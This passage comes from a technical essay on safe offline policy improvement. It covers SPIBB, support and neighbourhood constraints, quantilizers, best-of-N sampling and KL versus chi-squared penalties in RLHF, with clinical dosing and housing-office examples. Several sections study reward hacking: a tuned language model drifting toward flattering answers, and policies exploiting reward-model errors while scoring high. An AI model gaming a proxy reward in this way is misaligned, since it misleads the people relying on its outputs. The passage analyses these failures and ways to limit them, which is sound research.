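Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy, $\alpha$ sets how strongly the new policy favours high estimates, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight it gives to the behaviour policy's probabilities. We set $\alpha$ to 10 percentage points of survival. With $\lambda=0$, the new policy ignores the behaviour policy's probabilities except to exclude actions with probability zero, and it gives dose C to 73.6% of patients. Setting $\lambda=\alpha$ gives the exponential tilt produced by a KL penalty, as in language-model training, and 6.6% of patients get dose C. At $\lambda=2\alpha$, the policy comes close to imitating the most common choice,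 and only 0.09% of patients get dose C.

Their algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ during training to keep the average log propensity of the chosen actions above a target. Someone still has to choose the target. Because the constraint applies only to the average, as with an averaged KL limit, the policy can still depart far from the logged behaviour in a few states.

### Falling back on the clinicians

An odds cap or a KL limit treats a propensity of 1% the same way whether ten patients received the action or ten thousand. Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, instead constrain the policy according to how often each action appears in each state. If an action appears in a state fewer than $N$ times, their algorithm copies its probability from the behaviour policy. It gives all the remaining probability to whichever of the other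 actions has the highest estimated value.

With a threshold of 50, dose C stays at 1% and dose B gets the other 99%. Survival is 75.15% if dose C's estimate is right and 74.85% if its true rate is 60%. In both cases, survival is higher than under the odds cap or the KL limit. With a threshold of 100, dose B also has too few examples, so the policy is the same as the clinicians'.

Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned policy is at most slightly worse than the behaviour policy. The margin shrinks as $N$ grows, because the policy changes only where it has at least $N$ examples. But a tight bound requires an enormous $N$. For a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves and a discount factor of 0.95, reducing the bound's error term to a tenth of the largest possible value at 95% confidence takes about 33 million examples of each move from each square. In practice,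 Laroche and colleagues tune $N$ instead. Across 100,000 repetitions of tests on small simulated problems, their method did better than its competitors both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

Copying a rare action's probability also preserves the clinicians' rare mistakes. A variant lets the policy lower the probability of rare actions but never raise it. This variant lacks the guarantee, though Laroche and colleagues found it even safer in most experiments.

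The threshold also creates a sudden jump between changing nothing and changing everything. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace it with a budget for each state:

$$\sum_a e(s,a)\,\big|\pi(a\mid s)-\pi_\beta(a\mid s)\big|\le\epsilon,$$

where $e(s,a)$ is an error bound proportional to one over the square root of the number of examples. In the dose example, moving a patient from A to C uses about 2.5 times as much of the budget as moving one from A to B. With 100 times as many records, the same budget would allow shifts ten times as large. Like pessimistic policy learning, this lets the policy depart further from the log as evidence accumulates.

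Both methods assume a known behaviour policy, which hospital records don't provide. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate it from the log, prove a guarantee relative to the true behaviour policy and report little loss of performance. For sepsis, counting is harder than estimating the policy because almost every state appears only once. The analyst therefore has to decide which patients are similar enough to count together, and makes the same choice when setting $\delta$ for eligible actions.

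### Nearby actions and current benchmarks

Eligible actions rely on evidence from similar patients, while Mao and colleagues' *neighbourhood constraint* relies on evidence from similar actions, such as slightly larger or smaller doses. When the algorithm computes the target for its value function, it may choose any action within a certain radius of a logged one. The radius is smaller around actions that did better than average for their state and larger around those that did worse, so the search can move further from poor choices.

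This can allow an action the behaviour policy would never take. Mao and colleagues prove, under idealised conditions, that the value function's predictions for two nearby actions must be similar, but both predictions can still be far from the truth. If outcomes change sharply at some dose, a smooth prediction will miss that change.

They tested the constraint on D4RL, a standard collection of simulated robot tasks where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The table gives average scores for some of the methods they compared. IQL uses only logged actions in its targets.

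| Constraint | Method | 15 walking and running datasets | 6 maze datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood | ANQ | 79.6 | 73.6 |
| Support | SPOT | 76.0 | 59.9 |
| Support | BEAR | 38.8 | 23.7 |
| Logged actions only | IQL | 68.9 | 65.4 |
| Density | TD3+BC | 67.5 | 20.0 |
| Density | CQL | 67.3 | 36.3 |

SPOT and BEAR both use a support constraint, but their scores differ by about 37 points on the walking and running datasets and 36 on the mazes, so the type of constraint explains only part of the ranking. The neighbourhood method's advantage was largest when the data came mostly from random behaviour or when Mao and colleagues discarded much of the log.

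Han and colleagues also tested their method on NeoRL2, a newer benchmark with delays, disturbances and small datasets. It averaged 73.2 over seven tasks, compared with 60.9 for the logged behaviour. Five of the seven rival methods did worse than the logged behaviour. The exceptions were plain imitation and TD3+BC, which adds an imitation penalty to a value function. In the task of controlling blood sugar, their method scored 94.9, the logged behaviour scored 73.9, and the same five rivals all scored below 30.

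The method depends on an estimate of the behaviour policy. On two of nine walking and running datasets, a more flexible estimator did noticeably worse than a simple one. The flexible estimator gave too much probability to actions that weren't in the log, so the constraint allowed actions it should have discouraged.

Staying within the support doesn't prevent errors there either. In *LASER*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2026) trained a network called a decoder to turn random points into imitations of logged actions, then trained a policy to choose the points. In a simple navigation task, the policy stayed within the support but followed a false peak in the value function and got stuck against a wall. Rewarding the policy for varying its choices solved this. In 34 of 40 settings of OGBench, another robot benchmark, the resulting method's average success rate was within 5% of the best.

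Zhang and colleagues present this as a support constraint, but their main version also keeps the policy close to logged behaviour. Choosing points uniformly at random reproduces the decoder's imitation of the log, and the optimal policy is an exponential tilt of that imitation, as it would be under a KL penalty. In one task, changing the distribution of random points made little difference to the final success rate, and they take this as evidence that the variety matters separately from closeness to the log. They also warn that a support constraint would allow any unsafe actions in the logged data.

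### One step or several

Improving the policy in stages also loosens a constraint if each stage's departure is measured from the previous policy instead of from the log. The limits then compound, so four stages, each with an odds cap of 1.5, could multiply the clinicians' odds of choosing an action by about 5.1.

With a fixed value function and a KL penalty, four quarter-size steps give the same policy as one full step, just as doubling the odds twice matched quadrupling them once. In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) prove that with a squared-distance penalty, two steps can reach policies that no single step can. They also compare one step with up to four on nine D4RL datasets, using TD3+BC and varying the total step size.

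| Total step size | Average score, one step | Average score, four steps |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The number of steps mattered little when the total change was small. When the total was larger, splitting it into several steps made the result much less sensitive to the step size, although even four steps often failed at the largest totals. Results with other learning methods were mixed, and on some expert datasets a single step worked but performance collapsed with several.

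Measuring each stage's departure from the previous policy may not explain the gain. When Choi and colleagues measured the later stages' departures from the first stage's policy instead, the average score was 0.73 points higher. Splitting a fixed total across stages also makes the first step smaller, and their algorithm uses the first stage's policy to choose the actions in the value function's targets. In a separate check, those actions stayed closer to the logged actions than TD3+BC's did, while the final policy moved further away.

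## Quantilizers: capping how much likelier any action may become

The sepsis policies can fail because too few patients received a given dose to show how well it works. A policy can also fail because it pursues the wrong goal. Designers usually train a system on a *proxy reward*, a measurable score that may leave out things they care about. For example, an AI system told to make money on the stock market could cause a crash if its score didn't account for crashes.

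That example comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who proposed *quantilizers* in 2015 to limit this kind of damage. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, a quantilizer takes a proxy reward, a trusted reference policy such as ordinary human behaviour, and a fraction $q$ (earlier, $q$ stood for the new probability). It ranks the possible actions by proxy reward and keeps the top-ranked ones that together make up a share $q$ of the reference policy's probability. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to their reference probabilities. With $q=1$ it copies the reference policy, and as $q$ approaches zero it always takes the highest-scoring action that the reference policy might take.

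In the earlier dose example, clinicians gave dose A to 90% of patients, B to 9% and C to 1%, and recorded survival was 70%, 75% and 90% respectively. If recorded survival is the proxy, doses B and C make up the top tenth of logged choices, so a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ gives B to 90% of patients and C to 10%.

### Limiting costs that nobody has listed

A quantilizer divides the reference probability of each action it keeps by $q$, except that the action at the cutoff may get less, so that the total is one. All other actions get zero. No action therefore becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely, so $\pi(a)\le\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative, multiplying both sides by the cost and adding up over all actions gives

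$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,c(a)\ \le\ \frac1q\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,c(a).$$

Suppose the reference policy causes some disaster once in a million decisions. With $q=0.1$, the quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. It reaches that limit if every disastrous action scores in the top tenth, and never causes the disaster if none of them do. A system that maximises the proxy would cause the disaster every time if a disastrous action had the highest score.

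The designers don't need to know which actions are disastrous, only that the reference policy rarely takes them. But the protection weakens as $q$ falls, and can disappear entirely. If the reference policy takes a disastrous action one time in a million, the limit on the quantilizer's probability of taking one is one in 1,000 at $q=0.001$ and 100% at $q=0.000001$.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to faulty reward readings. The agent visits every state, then randomly chooses one whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If ten states qualify and one of their readings is false, the agent has at least a 90% chance of choosing a state whose true reward is also above the threshold. An agent that maximised observed reward would settle in the faulty state if that state had the highest reading.

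### Why keep the top fraction

Suppose a designer requires that no expected cost rise more than $1/q$-fold, whatever the cost turns out to be. A cost that falls on a single action rises in proportion to that action's probability, so the requirement caps every density ratio at $1/q$. A quantilizer gets the highest average proxy reward under this cap by giving the best-scoring action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one.

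Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, states Taylor's theorem in terms of true reward, which is the proxy plus a hidden part. The theorem assumes that the hidden part is never positive, so the proxy may overrate an action but never underrates one. It also assumes that the loss from this hidden part averages at most $k$ under the reference policy. A quantilizer's average true reward is then at least its average proxy reward minus $k/q$, and no other policy with the same largest density ratio has a better worst case. If a policy takes actions that the reference policy never takes, its loss has no worst-case limit, because losses from those actions don't count towards $k$.

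Adding a bonus for imitation to the proxy doesn't give the same guarantee. Carey notes that many such methods still choose the single action with the highest sum of proxy and bonus. If actions vary continuously, any single action has probability zero under the demonstrations, so the possible loss is again unlimited.

The dose example shows how the guarantee depends on $q$. Suppose the estimate for dose C could be 30 points too high. Clinicians give it to 1% of patients, so the hidden loss under their policy could average 0.3 points. The last column of the table gives the lowest possible survival rate if the hidden loss averages at most 0.3 points under the clinicians' policy, whichever doses it falls on.

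| $q$ | A | B | C | Estimated survival | Guaranteed survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 70.65% | 70.35% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 18% | 2% | 71.3% | 70.7% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 76.5% | 73.5% |
| 0.05 | 0% | 80% | 20% | 78% | 72% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 90% | 60% |

The guarantee is best at $q=0.1$, but finding that value requires knowing $k$. Someone who looked only at estimated survival would keep lowering $q$.

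### The same guarantee from an odds cap

An odds cap of $\Gamma$ keeps every density ratio at or below $\Gamma$, so the same calculation applies with $\Gamma$ in place of $1/q$. Any non-negative cost can rise at most $\Gamma$-fold in expectation, so with $\Gamma=10$ the one-in-a-million disaster has at most a 1-in-100,000 chance per decision. If actions have several parts, the cap must apply to whole combinations, as in the example of the six care processes.

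An odds cap also keeps density ratios above $1/\Gamma$, so every action in the support remains possible, including the low-ranked ones that a quantilizer never takes. In the dose example with $\Gamma=10$, the best policy under this cap gives A to 47.4% of patients, B to 43.5% and C to 9.2%. Estimated survival is 74.0%, or 71.3% if dose C's true survival rate is 60%. Both figures are more than two points below the quantilizer's.

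The odds cap does better if low-ranked actions have benefits that the proxy misses. If dose A protected patients' kidneys, for instance, the quantilizer would lose that benefit entirely, while the odds-capped policy would keep about half of it. In general, an odds cap preserves at least $1/\Gamma$ of any such benefit.

With only two options, a quantilizer always picks the higher-scoring one if that option already has a probability of at least $q$. If escalation scores higher, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would escalate every damp report, up from 50%. An odds cap of 10 would allow at most 90.9%, so the office would still send some letters and record how well they worked. For noise complaints, which are now escalated 1% of the time, the limits are nearly the same, at 10% for the quantilizer and 9.2% for the odds cap.

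### When hidden effects can be good

Carey shows that if the true reward can exceed the proxy by up to $c$, the quantilizer's guarantee falls by a further $(1-q)c/q$, which is $9c$ at $q=0.1$. This is because benefits missing from the proxy can offset harms missing from it in the reference policy's average, and a quantilizer may drop those benefits while making the harms more likely.

Suppose two actions each make up 1% of the reference policy. One does 1,000 points of hidden harm and the other 1,000 points of hidden good, so they cancel out on average under the reference policy. If the harmful one scores near the top and the good one near the bottom, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ takes the harmful action 10% of the time and never takes the good one, for an average loss of 100 points. An odds cap of 10 only reduces the average loss to about 91 points.

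Carey proves that if hidden effects are unlimited in both directions, only exact imitation of the reference policy has any guarantee. If harms are limited but benefits are not, either imitation or maximising the proxy gives the best guarantee, and no quantilizer in between can improve on it. Taylor's theorem therefore best suits tasks where people's ordinary choices seldom have large effects that the score ignores. MIRI notes that Taylor herself identified the problem of ordinary actions with very good or very bad consequences.

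### Tests in three simulated environments

Carey also tested quantilizers in three standard environments, after changing the reward so that the proxy differed from the true goal.

| Environment | Human trajectories | Proxy reward | True reward | What the proxy optimiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Minus one point per time step | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
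| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Time plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey ranked the human trajectories by proxy reward and trained neural networks, the quantilizers, to imitate the top fraction $q$. Carey compared them with networks that imitated all the trajectories and with reinforcement-learning agents that maximised the proxy. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents in all three environments. But they clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, and only with $q=0.01$. In the other two environments they did somewhat worse than imitation.

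The paper's methods description gives a range of 0.125 to 0.5 for the tested values of $q$, but its results chart shows 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, so the best Hopper result lies outside the stated range.

Small samples may explain part of the pattern, since the top 1% is about 38 trajectories in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so selecting by the proxy picked out good demonstrations even though maximising it made the robot fall. Quantilizing should in theory have worked best in Video Pinball, the only one of the three where the hidden part could never be positive. However, the guarantee doesn't strictly cover any of these networks, because they only approximate the quantilizer's choices.

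### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N sampling*, a common technique for language models, puts a similar cap on density ratios. A model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a *reward model*, which predicts how good each response is, picks the highest-scoring one. A response can be picked only if it is among the $N$ drawn, and the chance of that is at most $N$ times its probability in a single draw. The density ratio therefore never exceeds $N$, so best-of-10 has the same cost guarantee as a quantilizer with $q=0.1$.

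*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that best-of-$N$ sampling returns a given response when no two responses have the same score. This probability is $F^N-F_-^N$, where $F$ is the chance that a single draw scores no higher than the response and $F_-$ is the chance that it scores strictly lower. With two equally likely responses, the worse one is returned only if all $N$ draws produce it, which has probability $1/2^N$.

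Best-of-10 only roughly approximates a quantilizer. If each response is rare, the winner comes from the top tenth about 65% of the time. A median response keeps about 2% of its original probability, whereas a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ would give it zero probability. Drawing 1,000 responses and picking at random from the best 100 would come much closer, and the largest possible density ratio would still be 10.

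The two methods also differ in KL divergence. For a quantilizer it is $\log(1/q)$, or 2.30 at $q=0.1$. For best-of-N, Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or 1.40 at $N=10$. Earlier work had treated this upper bound as the exact value.

Increasing $N$ in best-of-N loosens the cap. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) applied best-of-N to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. As $N$ increased, accuracy rose at first and then fell, even though the reward model gave the chosen answers high scores.

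Their theory includes an error term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary responses. The average squared density ratio is at most $N$, so the average error on the chosen responses can't exceed $\varepsilon\sqrt N$. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, this bound is 0.1 for $N=4$ and 0.5 for $N=100$. At $N=400$ it reaches 1, the full range of rewards, so the bound guarantees nothing. The same formula holds for quantilizers and odds caps, with $1/q$ or $\Gamma$ in place of $N$.

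In best-of-$N$, $N$ sets both the amount of computation and the cap. Huang and colleagues separate the two with a chi-squared penalty of strength $\beta$. Responses below a cutoff score $\lambda$ get zero probability, as with a quantilizer, and those above it have a density ratio of $(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta$, where $\hat r$ is the response's score. The largest ratio does not depend on $N$, so extra samples make the method more accurate without loosening the cap. In their experiments, accuracy stayed roughly level or improved as $N$ grew.

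A well-chosen $N$ may be enough in practice. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than the chi-squared method in those experiments, in either accuracy or computation. They also prove that it is optimal when success is measured by how often a response beats one from the original model. But too large an $N$ still leads to *reward hacking*, in which the chosen responses score highly but are poor.

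To prevent this, they penalise

$$\sum_a\max\{\pi(a)-M\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a),\,0\},$$

the total probability by which a policy exceeds a density-ratio cap of $M$, and prove that performance then doesn't decline as $N$ grows. If the penalty is heavy enough, the policy with the highest penalised score is exactly Taylor's quantilizer with $q=1/M$.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps the selection rule unchanged but lowers the scores of responses that look unlike the model's typical output, making them less likely to be selected. This resembles the pessimistic policy learning described earlier, and it depends on the penalty being small for good responses and large for misleading ones.

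### How small can the fraction be?

*Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that lowering $q$ is tempting because it seems to improve performance, but the risk grows until the system fails, possibly without warning. The dose example has this pattern once $q$ falls below 0.1.

Hard tasks require a small $q$. Suppose one human plan in 1,000 would solve a problem, and one in a million would score well but cause a disaster. To choose a working plan reliably, a quantilizer needs $q$ to be about 0.001, and the disaster could then happen up to one time in 1,000. If working plans were also one in a million, the disaster could happen every time. The method is therefore safest for tasks that people already manage fairly often, but it also improves least on human performance there.

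A theoretical result offers some support for stopping partway. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising a proxy, unless specifying the proxy takes an astronomical amount of information. Some proxies that take much less information to specify still improve on existing performance if the agent optimises them weakly enough. But the theorem doesn't identify these proxies, and a designer may not choose one of them. According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), as selection gets stronger, true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout.

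Another worry is that a quantilizer might build a system that maximises the proxy without any cap. MIRI replies that a quantilizer is very unlikely to do so if the reference policy is extremely unlikely to, because quantilizing makes building such a system at most $1/q$ times as likely. That is reassuring if the reference policy describes office workers, but less so if it describes AI engineers, whose work includes building optimisers. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no particular reason to keep the same rule when it modifies itself.

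The guarantee also weakens over repeated decisions, because the caps multiply. Applying $q$ once to a whole plan avoids this but may take a lot of computation, since finding a plan in the best millionth takes about a million samples on average. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, doubts that the benefit justifies the computation, and the LessWrong forum entry *Quantilization* calls quantilizers more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Best-of-N is practical at modest $N$, and Meta used it to produce training examples for its Llama 2 language model.

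The guarantee also depends on the reference policy. If that policy causes harm 1% of the time, a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ may cause it up to 10% of the time. Jermyn considers using a generative model as the reference policy, which makes sampling easy, but such a model only estimates how people behave and may take a harmful action more often than they would.

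## Language models tuned on logged responses: the KL penalty as an odds shift

Best-of-N requires a model to write many responses to every prompt, so developers more often change the model itself. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their preferences. Developers then train the language model to produce responses with high predicted reward, while penalising its KL divergence from the starting model, called the reference policy. The reference policy often wrote the responses that people compared, which makes it the behaviour policy too. An action here is a whole response.

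### How the penalty multiplies odds

For a given prompt, let $r(y)$ be the reward for response $y$ and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty. Training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The best policy is an exponential tilt of the reference policy:

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')\,e^{r(y')/\beta}.$$

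Solving this formula for the reward gives $r(y)=\beta\log\{\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\}+\beta\log Z$, and substituting that into the objective gives $\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero if $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise, so $\pi^*$ maximizes the objective.

With only two candidate responses, dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z$:

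$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{\{r(y_1)-r(y_2)\}/\beta}.$$

This is exactly Kennedy's shift, with $\delta=e^{\{r(y_1)-r(y_2)\}/\beta}$. Suppose the housing office uses a language model to answer tenants, and the reference model gives a careful answer 80% of the time and a flattering one 20%. If the flattering answer scores 0.1 higher, a penalty of $\beta=0.1$ gives $\delta=2.7$ and raises the flattering answer's share to about 40%. With $\beta=0.01$, $\delta$ is about 22,000 and the model almost always gives the flattering answer.

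With more than two responses, the odds between any pair still change in this way. The odds of one response against all the others change by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by the average of the same quantity among the others. If all rewards lie within a range $R$, that factor is between $e^{-R/\beta}$ and $e^{R/\beta}$, so the best policy obeys an odds cap of

$$\Gamma=e^{R/\beta}.$$

For $R=1$, the cap is 2.7 at $\beta=1$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. At $\beta=0.001$ it is about $10^{434}$, which is too large to impose any practical limit.

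Under a KL penalty, the odds shift grows with the reward difference, whereas under an explicit odds cap the best policy always shifts the odds by the full amount allowed. With a KL penalty of $\beta=0.1$, a reward difference of 0.01 changes the odds by only about 10%.

Reward models usually assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the odds of people preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ are $e^{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}$. The odds factor is therefore the preference odds raised to the power $1/\beta$. If three people in four prefer one response to another, training with $\beta=1$ triples the odds that the policy produces the preferred response rather than the other, and training with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies those odds by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a reward model. Its training objective comes from the same formula, so it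 aims at the same shift.

### A one-in-a-million response

Developers can also set a budget for the KL divergence and adjust $\beta$ to meet it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BandPO*, work out how far a divergence budget lets a single action rise. The action rises furthest when all other actions shrink in the same proportion. For a KL budget $K$, an action with reference probability $p$ can therefore reach the probability $q$ that solves

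$$q\log\frac qp+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}=K.$$

The next table compares a KL budget of 1 with a chi-squared budget of 1 and an odds cap of 2.7.

| Reference probability | KL at most 1 | Chi-squared at most 1 | Odds cap of 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 22% | 3.3% | 2.7 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.5% | 0.1% | 2.7 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 5.9% | 0.003% | 2.7 in a billion |

Under the KL budget, a one-in-a-million response can become 95,000 times as likely. This is consistent with the cap of $e^{R/\beta}$, because $\beta$ can fall while the budget stays fixed. If the rare response has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0, the policy uses up the budget when $\beta$ is about 0.087, which makes the cap about 105,000.

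Li and colleagues consider it an advantage that a divergence budget lets the probability of a rare action increase by a large factor. A rare step may be crucial to solving a maths problem, and a fixed cap on ratios would stop the model from learning it quickly. But the same freedom lets a model learn a rare response that scores well only because of a mistake in the reward, and the comparisons contain the least evidence about rare responses.

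### Over-optimisation

A reward model's score can keep rising while the responses get worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this *over-optimisation* in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgements, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained other reward models, the proxies, on its preferences, then optimised against the proxies. With both reinforcement learning and best-of-N, the gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, then levelled off or fell.

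For reinforcement learning, their formula for the gain in gold score is

$$d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The gain peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and returns to zero at $d=e^{a/b}$. The best stopping point is therefore at only $1/e^2$, or 14%, of the KL divergence that wipes out the whole gain. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the formula also fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. A quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

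More comparisons delay the peak, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards, and prove that the largest achievable gain is roughly proportional to

$$\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log M\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL budget and $M$ is the number of comparisons. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, a larger budget gives the optimiser more freedom without more information about which responses are good. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\log M$ from 6.4 to 12.6, so 500 times as much data supports only about 40% more gain.

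Aouad and colleagues tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each of 128 prompts, the reference model wrote 8,192 responses, and they applied best-of-N or an exponential tilt to that pool. For the smallest proxy under best-of-N, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and $\sqrt M$ explained 80.3%. The results show that returns to data diminish sharply, but for this proxy they barely distinguish the first two formulas. $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better for the larger proxies. They located each peak using the gold scores, which a developer with only the proxy can't do.

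The square-root pattern also depends on extreme rewards being very rare. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves it as an upper bound when the reward's tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that if the error in the reward has heavy tails, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows, some policies can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward with little KL divergence from the reference model, while being no more useful than that model.

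Suppose the proxy overrates a one-in-a-million response by 100 points and a one-in-a-trillion response by 10,000 points. To raise the average proxy reward by one point, a policy must give the first response 1% of the time or the second 0.01% of the time. The KL divergence is 0.082 for the first and 0.0017 for the second, so exploiting the bigger error incurs a smaller KL penalty. The chi-squared divergence is larger for the bigger error, at about 10,000 compared with 100. Capping the increase in any response's odds at a factor of 2.7 would prevent both exploits, since the first response could then add at most 0.00027 points and the second even less. Kwa and colleagues measured reward models that appeared to have light tails, but they warn that future sources of reward may not.

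### Penalising large ratios more heavily

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. In DPO this is a one-line change that replaces the logarithm of the density ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm. The largest possible ratio falls from about $e^{R/\beta}$ to about $1+R/\beta$. Suppose a response with a one-in-a-million probability has a reward of 1, all others have a reward of 0, and $\beta=0.1$. Tuning with the KL penalty alone raises that response's probability to 2.2%, while tuning with both penalties raises it to about 9 in a million.

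Their worked example shows how this helps when data are scarce. One ordinary response makes up half of the reference model's output and is worth 0.5. Two rare responses make up 0.05% each, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All remaining responses are worth 0. With 1,000 comparisons, there is about a 14% chance that neither rare response appears, and the reward model may then give the higher reward to the wrong one.

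If that happens and $\beta=0.05$, the policy with only a KL penalty gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time. Its average value is 0.02, compared with 0.25 for the reference model. With the chi-squared penalty added, the policy gives the ordinary response 99% of the time and has an average value of 0.50. Careful tuning would avoid most of the damage here, since raising $\beta$ to 0.15 makes the KL-only policy give the ordinary response 94% of the time. Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which no value of $\beta$ works well for DPO.

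They also prove an error bound for their method that needs only single-policy coverage, but the bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 22,000 at $R=5$, so the theorem is better evidence for the choice of penalty than for the safety of any particular model.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach the chi-squared divergence from a different starting point. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of $\rho$ over the states and actions that the reference policy produces. If $G_{\text{true}}$ and $G_{\text{proxy}}$ are a new policy's gains over the reference policy, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, then

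$$G_{\text{true}}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(G_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\chi^2$ compares how often each state-action pair occurs under the two policies. With a correlation of 0.8 and a chi-squared divergence of 1, the true reward must improve if the proxy improves by more than 0.6 standard deviations. The largest possible proxy gain at that divergence is one standard deviation, which would guarantee a true gain of half a standard deviation.

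Measuring visited states matters because small changes in action can add up. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions but left patients with dangerous glucose levels. A chatbot that writes a single response reaches no later states, so measuring actions and measuring visited states give the same result.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five tasks. In the language model task, a larger reward model supplied the true reward and a smaller one supplied the proxy. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

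| Penalty | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Language model | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
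| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose task, penalising visited states made a large difference, and switching from KL to chi-squared made a small one. For the language model, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, but the KL results had a standard deviation of 0.27 between runs, so this is weak evidence that chi-squared is better there. The strength of each penalty was also tuned using the true reward, which isn't available in real use.

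### Learning from an older model's answers

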